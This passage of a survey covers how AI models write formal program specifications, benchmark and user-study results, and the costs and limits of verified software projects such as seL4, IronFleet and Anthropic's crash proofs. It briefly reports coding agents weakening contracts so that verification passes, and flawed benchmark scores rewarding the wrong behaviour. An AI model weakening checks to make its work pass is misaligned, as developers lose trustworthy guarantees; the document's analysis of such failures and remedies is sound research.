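The tests caught none of the 72 stricter postconditions. Their correct outputs come from running a reference program. For example, if that program happens to return the common elements in the order of the first list, every correct input-output pair has that order, so a postcondition that wrongly requires it is consistent with all of them.

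Some looser preconditions passed the tests for a different reason. In one task, the precondition required N to be above zero and the array to have length N. Deleting the first requirement admitted N = 0, but every invalid input in the tests also had the wrong length, so the precondition still rejected them. A test input that broke only the deleted requirement would have caught the change.

### When the reference is wrong

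Most of these figures depend on the reference contracts being right, and some are not. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 of their 762 references by looking for suspicious patterns, such as several models' contracts all being stricter than the reference in the same way. Two judges and an expert then found candidate defects in 36. Of these, 20 lacked a guarantee and 6 were vacuous. Because the 61 were chosen for looking suspicious, the result gives no defect rate for the whole set. Wang and colleagues call the defects candidates because the reviewers compared each contract with its program, not with the original request.

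One reference for a function that finds the smallest number in an array didn't require the answer to be in the array. All 11 accepted contracts for this task, from five different models, did require it, so the comparison had marked them all as different. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it. The other was still marked as different because the comparison also covers empty arrays, which the precondition excludes.

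Nair and colleagues found a fault much like the one in the common-elements contract. CLEVER's reference specification for the area of a triangle with base a and height h has one rule for a = 0 and another for every other a. A misplaced implication puts both rules under the condition a = 0, so the specification requires nothing for any real triangle. With base 2 and height 3, it accepts an area of 999, while the model's own specification requires 3.

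A benchmark with references like these gives a model a lower score for writing a better contract. Using that score as a reward would train or select models for the wrong thing.

### What newer models achieve

Agarwal and colleagues test specifications on concrete cases instead of comparing them with references. For Verus-SpecGym, they gave agents 581 problems from the competition site Codeforces, with Verus, three sample tests and a budget of $2.50 per problem. The hidden tests include "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models did so for 22% to 26%, and many of their failed specifications didn't compile.

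The specifications were often too weak, meaning that they accepted invalid inputs or incorrect outputs. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77% if the tests had covered only valid inputs and correct outputs. Its wrong specifications usually didn't come from misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues also had it write a Python program for each of 187 problems on which its specification was wrong, and 153 of the programs were correct.

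Xie and colleagues found an even larger gap between models' success at writing code and at writing specifications on VeriContest, where models got one attempt and no tools. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and correct specifications for 57.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.4% on code and 27.2% on specifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on Verus-SpecGym, got only 22.6% of the specifications right on VeriContest. The two benchmarks differ in their problems and grading, but the ability to run Verus and fix errors on Verus-SpecGym probably accounts for much of the difference between Gemini's scores.

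*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. Models wrote Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval exercises, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that each specification accepted the correct output on hundreds of tests. Gemini's own specifications passed most often, on 28% of the exercises, while DeepSeek-V3.1's passed on 1%.

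These scores reflect the prover's ability more than the quality of the specifications. Experts had written their own specifications for all 164 exercises, and the same prover completed every test for only 30.5% of them. A score of 28% is therefore close to the highest the method can give. Yang and colleagues also found that invalid syntax was the first obstacle. About 78% of Gemini's specifications compiled, compared with 8% of DeepSeek's.

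No specification in the study that accepted all the correct outputs then failed the test with altered outputs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a specification failed only if it accepted a wrong output and the model noticed this and proved it.

C programs can also be proved correct against contracts that don't capture the original request. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang and Sun, 2026) describes VeriGen-C, which uses GPT-5.4 to write C code together with a contract and then checks the contract against the request. On HumanEval exercises, the verifier proved 95 of 164 programs correct, but only 73 also passed the contract check. Across three benchmarks, the check rejected 51 of 298 proved programs. Of these, 17 had what Wang and Sun call "shell-only" contracts, which cover only matters such as memory safety and the range of the result. The other 34 had contracts that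 contradicted the request or were too unclear to match with it.

The instructions given to the model made a large difference. VeriGen-C includes guidance on writing code and contracts that a verifier can handle. On 201 LiveCodeBench problems, 104 programs were proved without this guidance, but the check rejected 54 of them. With the guidance, 142 were proved and the check rejected 24. The accepted contracts may still be far from complete, since a contract can pass by covering only one branch of the request.

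Stanford's *VeriBench* tests agents on translating Python programs into Lean files with specifications and proofs. Every file from Codex with GPT-5.4 and from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 compiled, but an AI judge gave their theorems only about 0.10 out of 1 for covering what the reference files state. That score may understate how many specifications were adequate, because a file can lose marks for leaving out a theorem that the reference's writers happened to include. Still, some files had theorems that would hold for any program, and others left nearly every proof as `sorry`.

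### What the remedies can and cannot do

Freezing the contract before the agent starts on the code prevents the weakening that Bakšys and colleagues saw. In ATLAS, the model may add postconditions while it writes the program, but it must keep the original ones and leave the preconditions unchanged. A simple program can enforce this, as in AxDafny. Freezing doesn't fix a contract that was already wrong, so the tests on input-output pairs have to come first. ATLAS produced 2,751 verified programs this way, but it started from problems that already came with tests and a working Python solution, which a developer starting something new doesn't have.

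A second model can review the contract, though the evidence on AI judges is mixed. When GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that Agarwal and colleagues' tests had shown to be wrong, it approved 49 (26%). VeriGen-C's checker did much better. An expert who labelled all 298 proved programs without seeing the checker's verdicts agreed with 97% of its decisions to accept or reject. Its task was easier, since it checks for some real content from the request rather than an exact match. It also works through the request clause by clause, and fixed rules make the final decision, which may be a better design than asking for an overall opinion.

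A judge's scores also depend on what it reads. In Wang and colleagues' study, a judge gave accepted contracts an average of 0.93 out of 1 when it compared them with the accompanying code, although fewer than half were provably equivalent to the reference. The average fell to 0.78 when the judge saw the reference instead of the code. A judge that infers a program's purpose from its code will tend to approve any contract that fits the code.

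*Clover* (2023) checks whether code, its formal annotations and its plain-English docstring all agree. Dafny checks the code against the annotations. For the other checks, a language model reconstructs one of the three from another, such as the code from the annotations alone, and the system tests whether the result matches the original.

This could well expose the weakness of the `==>` contract. A model that sees only the contract might write a program that returns an empty list, which wouldn't match code that collects the common elements. But the model might also infer the purpose from the name `CommonElements` and write the right program anyway, which would hide the gap. Replacing the names with neutral ones before the reconstruction would make that less likely.

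Agreement among three documents is better evidence if different people or models wrote them, because a single agent may make the same mistake in all three. In the duplicates task, an agent could write a docstring, a contract and a program that all keep one copy of each number. Clover would find all three consistent, even though the developer wanted [1,3,4].

Every test in this section except the vacuity check is limited because it compares the contract with a proxy for the user's intention. Input-output pairs depend on the judgment of whoever decided which outputs were correct, and a reference contract depends on the judgment of its author. A vacuity check doesn't need a proxy, but it shows only that the contract requires something.

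If a specification doesn't say whether the common elements of [2,2] and [2,2] are [2] or [2,2], neither a proof nor more computing power can settle the question. In an example from *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), where the task is to find the longest common prefix of two strings, the developer confirmed that every input was allowed and that the five clauses of the postcondition were the intended ones. A tool could have shown that those clauses allow only one answer for each input, but only the developer could confirm that it was the answer they wanted.

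## Studies of how developers read and check specifications

Approving a specification protects developers only if they understand it. Researchers have tested whether developers understand specifications much less than they have tested models, and most of the studies have at most a few dozen participants.

### Choosing tests for a person to judge

TiCoder spares the user from reading any formal specification. A model writes many candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. If P programs pass a test and F fail it, the test's score is

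min(P, F) / max(P, F)

Suppose a model has written ten versions of `remove_duplicates`. Six keep one copy of each number, and four drop every number that appears more than once. The test that expects [1,3,4] for [1,2,3,2,4] passes on four programs and fails on six, so it scores 0.67. A test on [1,2,3] passes on all ten and scores 0. TiCoder discards the six failing programs if the user accepts the first test, or the four passing programs if the user rejects it.

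The score ignores programs that crash, so TiCoder can waste a question on an unhelpful test. For one function, the top-ranked test used an empty list, on which 8 programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The function wasn't meant to handle empty lists, so the right answer was "undefined", and TiCoder couldn't discard any programs.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested the method on 15 people in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). Lahiri, one of the researchers, calls them professional developers, but the paper lists six from industry and nine from academia. For each of three short Python tasks, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, participants had up to 15 minutes to say which of five candidate programs, if any, was correct. Four of the five were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5.

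Each participant used a different assistant for each task. One assistant showed all five programs. The other two first asked about two tests and removed any program that conflicted with the answers.

| What the participant did before seeing the programs | Correct | Time | Confidence (0 to 20) | Mental load (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 s | 13.5 | 45 |
| Accepted or rejected two tests | 84% | 284 s | 15.9 | 28 |
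| Wrote the expected output for two tests | 64% | 254 s | 15.9 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant (p = 0.001), as are both reductions in mental load. The rise to 64% and the differences in time and confidence are not significant. Each percentage is based on only 15 judgments. No whole number out of 15 comes to 84%, so the percentages are probably estimates from the statistical model rather than raw shares.

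Having fewer programs to choose from explains little of the gain. Participants who judged the tests correctly still saw three or four programs, so a random pick would have been right 25% to 33% of the time instead of 20%. But people using the first assistant got no tests, so the improvement may have come from having two well-chosen tests to look at, whether or not anyone asked a question about them.

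One test in the missing-number task used the list [1,2,4,6]. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3, which is wrong. Some of the people who accepted 0 might therefore have accepted 3 as well, although on another task everyone rejected the wrong outputs they saw. If a user accepts or supplies a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program.

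Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a user who never makes mistakes, taking the answers from a reference solution. One question raised GPT-4-turbo's success rate on HumanEval from 63% to 78%, and five raised it to 81%. With another version of GPT-4, one question worked better than putting all the benchmark's tests in the prompt (76% against 70%). But TiCoder chose from 100 programs per exercise, whereas a coding agent usually writes one and would have to write others before it could ask a question. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* describes a tool that also asks for help choosing between rival formalisations, but the tool found suitable pairs in only a few cases.

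### Properties and refinement types

*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) cites interviews about property-based testing in which professional developers said their main difficulties were writing generators for random inputs and finding properties that would meaningfully test their code. Harrison Goldstein and colleagues found that developers rarely go out of their way to write specifications and instead use properties when a good opportunity comes up. These interviews are about writing properties, so they don't show how often a developer who reads a weak property notices that it is weak.

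There is a little evidence of that kind for refinement types. For *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (2025), Gamboa, Reese and colleagues watched 12 Haskell programmers learn LiquidHaskell in sessions of up to two hours, and interviewed seven experienced users about their own projects. In one exercise, the newcomers wrote a type for a function that removes the first element of a queue. Several required the new queue to be shorter than the old one, rather than exactly one element shorter. The checker reported no error, since the weaker statement was true, and they noticed the difference only when they saw the solution.

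One newcomer correctly concluded that a failed check meant something was wrong, but a successful one might only mean that the type was too permissive. An experienced user had learned this when they added a definition to a project and every property passed. The new definition contradicted an existing one, which made the proofs vacuous.

The types also changed how people had to read the code. One function took two lists, and its precondition required the second to be exactly one element longer than the first. When the first list was empty, the function used only the first element of the second, which was the only element it had. A participant thought the function had mistakenly left out the rest of that list. Anyone reviewing such code without its types could report a bug that doesn't exist.

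Results for LiquidJava, a similar system for Java, are more encouraging. *User-Driven Design and Evaluation of Liquid Types in Java* (Wilson, 2023) reproduces the abstract of a study in which LiquidJava helped 30 Java developers find more bugs and debug faster. According to a project poster from CMU Portugal (2022), the refinements were easy to interpret, but partial ones might mislead developers. This is presumably because a reader can mistake an incomplete condition for the whole rule. LiquidJava's designers chose its syntax through surveys of developers and aimed it at common runtime errors, while Gamboa and colleagues' newcomers had to verify a fairly intricate data structure. The difference in difficulty may therefore be due more to the tasks than to the languages.

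### How people misread temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". TLA+ uses the first two. Suppose that the shop from the TLA+ example adds a rule about orders:

```text
(not shipped) until paid
```

An order that nobody ever pays for or ships obeys this rule in ordinary English but violates it in LTL, where "x until y" also requires y to happen eventually. Without "always" in front, the rule `cancelled => eventually refunded` applies only to an order that is already cancelled in the first state, although it looks as if it covers any cancellation.

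Both misreadings are common. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students on a logic course, and researchers who had used LTL, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows how often their translations were wrong.

| Group | Reading: formula to English | Writing: English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
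| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

About half of the 57 students misread "until", and the most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". The researchers chose questions that had produced revealing mistakes in an earlier round, so people would probably make fewer errors on typical formulas. Still, the formulas were tiny compared with a real specification, and the students had all studied the logic.

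A reader may paraphrase a formula correctly without seeing what it allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could see what specifications allow when written in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical values and time limits to temporal logic. Their 62 participants included members of the public and 13 people familiar with formal methods. Each saw 30 specifications for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, they had to say whether every plan that met it would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

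On average, participants got 45% right. Random guessing among the three answers would have averaged 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

More often than not, participants judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader with the same habit would miss the fault in the `==>` contract for common elements, because they would see that it accepts the right answer, [2,3], and not check whether it also accepts the empty list.

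Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly (a rank correlation of 0.28), and people who had it were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or made similar claims. None of the papers had tested this on anyone other than its authors.

### Reading contracts

Some of the evidence on contracts comes from studies of Z, an older notation that uses sets and logic to describe a system's state and the conditions on each operation. In an experiment by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, summarised by Siu and colleagues, students on a specification course were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79% about logical implications, and only 63% about incomplete operations. The 63% score is worrying because reviewers of AI-written contracts mainly need to notice what is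 missing.

Experts miss such gaps in Dafny too. The `==>` contract in the previous section is a simplified version of one that GPT-4 wrote and expert reviewers labelled "strong". According to Lahiri, automated tests on altered outputs exposed this labelling error and others, as well as two specifications that copying and pasting had made inconsistent. These are mistakes found in one dataset, not the results of an experiment, so they don't show how often experts overlook faults.

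Other studies of Dafny users examine different skills. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students each completed three small tasks with an AI tool and three without it. They had to write contracts and invariants that verified and were strong enough for the supplied tests, so the study measured writing skill. *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 experienced users about large projects. Neither study measures whether a developer would notice a missing clause in a contract from an agent.

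### Translating specifications back into prose

An AI agent can write a formal contract and then explain it in English, so that the user approves the explanation. Siu and colleagues' experiment included a simple version of this, without AI. The specifications came as formulas, decision trees, or indented text with every symbol replaced by English words. Participants tended to prefer the text, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy. Since each participant saw a mixture of formats, this result was not just due to which people got the text.

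That result supports the worry that prose makes a specification feel clearer without helping people find its faults. It doesn't show that prose makes them overconfident, because participants' confidence ratings differed little between formats. The prose they read also kept the structure of the formula, and a language model could write something much easier to follow.

A fluent translation can also hide an error in the contract. A literal translation of the `==>` contract is "every number in the result appears in both lists". A smoother one is "the result contains the numbers that the lists have in common", which is what the user asked for but not what the contract requires. A model that has seen the original request may well write the smoother version, and the user would approve it.

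*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) recommends keeping Z behind the scenes and showing users a mixture of English and simple mathematics. In its case study of an online bank, the AI's Z contract for a transfer named a user and an account but did not require the user to own the account. The proof that transfers neither create nor destroy money still succeeded, because money is conserved even when someone spends from another person's account. Farchi found the omission by reviewing the contract. The AI had translated it from Farchi's own specification in English and mathematics, which included the ownership rule, so Farchi knew what to look for. The case shows that review can catch what a proof misses, but it doesn't test whether a version in English and simple mathematics would have helped a user who couldn't read Z.

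Examples may be a safer supplement than paraphrase, because a tool can compute them from the formula itself. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes formalising dangerous traffic situations with the help of a program that displays behaviours matching a formula. The researchers found the program useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that, like TiCoder, asks the user to label example behaviours as acceptable or not. Users who are able to can also answer questions in plain English. Each label rules out every candidate formula that disagrees with it, and the method can start from millions of candidates. For the common-elements contract, it would be enough to ask whether an empty list is an acceptable answer for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4].

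### Does reading get harder as specifications say more?

Scores were lower with more expressive notations: 84% with TiCoder's tests, about 80% for paraphrasing LTL and 45% for signal temporal logic. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so the notation may not explain the drop. Greenman and colleagues' participants had studied LTL and only had to say what a formula meant. Siu and colleagues' participants, most of whom were new to formal methods, had to consider every plan that a formula allowed. They made slightly more errors with longer and more deeply nested formulas, but the effect was not significant.

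How hard a specification is to check probably depends at least as much on what the reader has to judge as on the notation. Judging one output is easier than judging everything a rule permits, whether the rule is in Python, Dafny or English. But an example also protects the user less, because it settles only one case.

To separate the two effects, researchers could plant the same fault in a Python contract, a Dafny contract and a Lean theorem. The fault could be the missing clause that lets `remove_duplicates` return [4,4,3,1]. Similar developers would then look for it, some with an AI's explanation and some without. None of the experiments described here made that comparison, so the effect of notation alone remains unmeasured for the specifications that coding agents now write.

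## What verified software has cost, by hand and with AI agents

Until recently, proving a whole program correct took specialists years, and few projects attempted it. Three of those projects show how much effort it took before AI agents could help.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. By 2009 its developers had proved that the C code does what its specification requires on every input. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the cost as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of code, so a function of ten lines would take a week. The total includes about nine person-years spent on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

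The proof works by refinement, as in TLA+. The top level is an abstract specification of 4,900 lines that describes the effect of each system call. The next level is a more detailed model, and the lowest is the C code. The team proved that each lower level does only what the level above it allows. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and several hundred lines of assembly code were correct. In 2013 researchers extended the proof to the kernel's machine code, so it no longer relied on the compiler being correct.

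CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified in Rocq. Its main theorem is that the compiled program does only what the source program allows. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. Leroy's 2009 count gives a lower ratio of about 5.4 lines of proof per line of compiler. The version he counted had 42,000 lines, of which 76% were proof, 14% were the compiler and 10% defined the languages involved. It took around three person-years.

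Microsoft's IronFleet consists of two distributed systems written in Dafny: a replicated service and a key-value store. *IronFleet*, by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, describes a blend of TLA-style refinement and Hoare logic. The specification of the replicated service requires a group of servers to behave like one machine. A protocol refines that specification, and the code on each server refines the protocol. This links the design to the code, which Amazon's TLA+ models did not do. The proofs account for lost, repeated and reordered packets, and they cover liveness as well as safety. The two systems took about 3.7 person-years and contain 5,100 lines of code and 39,000 lines of proof.

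### Bugs in verified systems

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested IronFleet and two other verified distributed systems, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. According to the study's abstract, the bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the proof, and some crashed servers while others returned wrong results or invalidated the verified guarantees (abstract posted to a mailing list by Jones, 2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*).

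Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, which is where distributed systems usually have their hardest bugs.

The lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that the service carries out each request exactly once. If a client resends a payment request because the reply got lost, a server that paid twice would still meet the specification.

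CompCert's record is similar. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes a 2011 study in which randomly generated C programs exposed bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest verification project by AI agents so far began with tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source libraries. Each library supplies one or more entry points, small functions that take a block of bytes and pass it to the library. For a C version of the duplicates task that works on bytes, an entry point might look like this:

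```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    uint8_t *result = malloc(size);
    if (result == NULL) return 0;
    size_t n = remove_duplicates(data, size, result);
    assert(n <= size);
    free(result);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls this function with millions of inputs and watches for crashes. But the function also contains nearly everything a theorem needs. It fixes what the input is and which code runs, and a crash is a fault whatever the library is for. The remaining step is to replace "the inputs the fuzzer tried" with "every input". In outline, with made-up names, the theorem is:

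```coq
Theorem fuzz_program_is_safe :
  forall input : list byte,
    length input < limit_64MB ->
    exits_normally (run riscv_linux fuzz_program input).
```

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports the property proved, which is that for inputs under 64 MB the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The proofs cover 239 entry points, about two per library.

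The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. In such a proof, the state is the processor's registers and memory, and each instruction turns one state into the next. A load from memory is safe only if the program may read from that address, so the proof must establish this for every load the program can reach. A loop is a jump back to an earlier instruction, and it needs an invariant, as a loop in Dafny does.

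OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that a typical program has 18,000 instructions and its proof has about 600,000 lines of Rocq. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. A line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so these proofs are much longer than seL4's relative to the source code, although they establish far less.

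OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, both put the total at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion. The lower figure is closer to the roughly 143 million lines in 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each.

While writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. A proof attempt can reveal such a bug because it must cover every load and store. If the program uses a length from a file without checking it, the proof fails at the instruction that relies on that length, even if no fuzzer produced a value that triggers the overflow.

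### What the crash proofs leave out

"No crash" is a weak specification for most libraries. A `remove_duplicates` that always sets n to 0 or one that keeps a copy of each number would satisfy the theorem above. The assertion in the entry point strengthens the theorem slightly by adding the length condition from the earlier refinement type. Developers could make the theorems much stronger by adding more assertions to their entry points, and each one would also improve the fuzzing.

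The theorem also covers only the code that an entry point reaches, and only when that code is called as the entry point calls it. An application that calls the library's functions in another order can still crash. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading libraries when a program starts) and misbehaving hardware among the risks outside the model.

The proofs also don't apply to the machine code that most people run. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the verified programs run on RISC-V and use musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a much larger version. The compiler produces different machine code for those machines. The bug fixes do carry over, because they change the source code, and they are probably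 worth more to most users than the proofs.

Two smaller parts of the project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. It also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of Python and proved in Verus that the interpreter matches the semantics of CPython, the standard Python interpreter.

The second proof depends on an accurate written description of what CPython does, so the researchers tested the description too. They ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs in both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET describes the remaining disagreements, roughly 850, as known edge cases. When an existing program has no formal specification, this kind of testing is a good way to check one written for it later.

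### A proof about an x86 program

Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 started on the harder machine, the 64-bit x86 processor, in mid-September 2026 and published a first result on October 30. With frontier AI models and expert guidance, they built a Lean model of how a Linux process runs on that processor. They then proved a security property of a program that uses glibc, from when the system starts it until it exits.

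Leip's comparison of `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text, shows why x86 is harder. In musl for RISC-V, the function has 14 instructions, 4 of which are branches. The version glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, and uses special instructions that handle many bytes at once. A plain C program with glibc also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own first line.

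The theorem is that every run that reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, ends in a specified way. A run may still get stuck or crash during glibc's start-up, though the theorem limits what the process may do in that case, such as what it may print. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the program ever reaches `main`, but running the program once would.

The proof assumes a particular model of processor, a kernel that never refuses the program's requests for memory, and no interference from outside. It also covers only single-threaded programs. Leip argues that the model has to be built only once, because later proofs can reuse it, while the statements about each program are much shorter than their proofs. Keles agrees that proofs about machine code reduce the trusted base, since they don't require a model of the programming language or trust in the compiler. But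 Keles still considers the remaining trusted base huge, because it includes descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a process, and both need checking.

### lean-zip and the code around a proof

For lean-zip, agents wrote new code in a language built for proofs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib to Lean, passed its test suite and proved it correct. Ten agents did the work without supervision. With shorter names, one of the main theorems is:

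```lean
theorem round_trip (original : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : original.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress original level) = .ok original
```

Decompressing the compressed data gives back the original, for any data under a gigabyte and at any compression level. Taken alone, this is a weak specification, because a pair of functions that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover input that `compress` did not produce, such as a damaged file or one designed by an attacker. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format, and its test suite checks compatibility, so the library does far more than this theorem requires.

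*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack by Claude on the lean-zip library. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might give up if told the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers then tried nearly 106 million inputs over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from the library.

They did find two other faults. One was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. The reader used the size listed in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

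The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers wraps around at 2^64, so for the largest possible n, which is 2^64 − 1, it reserved

(2^64 − 1 + 24) mod 2^64 = 23 bytes

and then tried to read far more than that into the space. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that time. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about functions in Lean's logic. The theorem simply assumes that the runtime carries those functions out correctly.

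*Keel* (2026) reports a better result from the same kind of test. Keel is a verified program, printed as C, that runs inside the Linux kernel and checks proofs about small programs that users want to load there. Its developers fed 64 million altered proofs to Keel and to an existing checker. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, whereas the other checker performed an undefined operation on some inputs and on others triggered warnings that can halt the machine. According to the paper, fuzzing can't add anything to the proof, but it tests whether real compiled C behaves as the proof's model of C predicts. The four fuzzing runs lasted half an hour each, which is very little time compared with writing a proof.

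### Sixteen fixes to the Claude Agent SDK

The projects so far connect the proof to the code, either by proving facts about the machine code or by writing the program in the prover's language. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a quicker method on the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. He asked Opus 5.5 to formalise the existing code in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order in which concurrent steps happen.

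In *The proof is in the spec*, an article from the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs are real and call the method an excellent way to find them. But they object to treating the proofs as evidence that the code is correct.

Part of their argument is that a Lean model can differ from the code it describes. When Claude reads a program and describes it in Lean, it may leave out an error path or assume that two operations never overlap, and the proof will still succeed. In the duplicates task, if the Lean model represented the input as a set, every theorem about removal would be trivial, because a set can't hold the same number twice and there would be nothing to remove.

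They prefer a mechanical translator, which applies fixed rules to each construct in the language, because correcting a wrong rule once fixes it for every program. A check that takes less work is to compile the model, run it and the original program on the same random inputs, and compare the results, much as Anthropic's researchers did with the two Python interpreters.

The rest of the argument is that the specification may not match the intention. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. Researchers gave one such model a false statement: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the precondition was never true and the false statement became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose Lean versions of graduate-level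 mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5%.

This criticism has little bearing on the 16 fixes, because a developer can reproduce a bug in the real code, and then it doesn't matter whether the model that led to it was accurate. But the fixes don't show how much the formal step contributed, since an agent that simply looked for race conditions might have found some of the same bugs. The contribution could still be large, because Specula, with its TLA+ models and traces, found far more bugs than plain Claude Code did in the same systems.

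### Parsers compiled from a specification

3DGen, the system in which agents translate internet standards into the language 3D, avoids the cost of proving each program separately. In 3D, the header of a UDP packet, one of the simplest formats, looks roughly like this:

```text
typedef struct _UDP_HEADER {
  UINT16BE SourcePort;
  UINT16BE DestinationPort;
  UINT16BE Length { Length >= 8 };
  UINT16BE Checksum;
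} UDP_HEADER;
```

Each line names a 16-bit field. The condition in braces works like a refinement type. The header is eight bytes long, so a packet with a smaller stated length is invalid. From this description, the toolchain generates C code and a machine-checked proof that the code accepts exactly the messages described and never reads outside them. Experts did the difficult part when they built the toolchain, so a new format needs only a new description.

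If an agent left out `{ Length >= 8 }`, however, the toolchain would produce a verified parser that accepts a length of 3. To look for such mistakes, 3DGen uses a solver to generate messages that a description accepts or rejects, or that one candidate description accepts and another rejects. An independent program that already reads the format then checks whether each message is valid. A new format has no such program, so a person would have to check the messages.

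This approach works because binary message formats have a lot in common. No similar language exists for most software.

### The projects side by side

The figures for CompCert and IronFleet are rounded, and every proof in the table also depends on its specification being right.

| Project | Specification | Code | Proof | Labour | What the proof establishes | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
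| seL4, 2009 | 4,900 lines | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years | System calls behave as specified | Isabelle, compiler, assembly code, hardware |
| CompCert, 2009 | 4,200 lines | 5,900 lines | 32,000 lines | 3 person-years | Compiled code does only what the source allows | Rocq, unverified front end, assembler |
| IronFleet, 2015 | under 100 lines per system | 5,100 lines | 39,000 lines | 3.7 person-years | Servers behave like one machine and keep responding | Dafny and its solver, compiler, operating system |
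| Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 | one fuzz entry point per theorem | about 18,000 instructions per program | about 600,000 lines per program | Claude, with researchers from two companies | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | Rocq, models of RISC-V and Linux |
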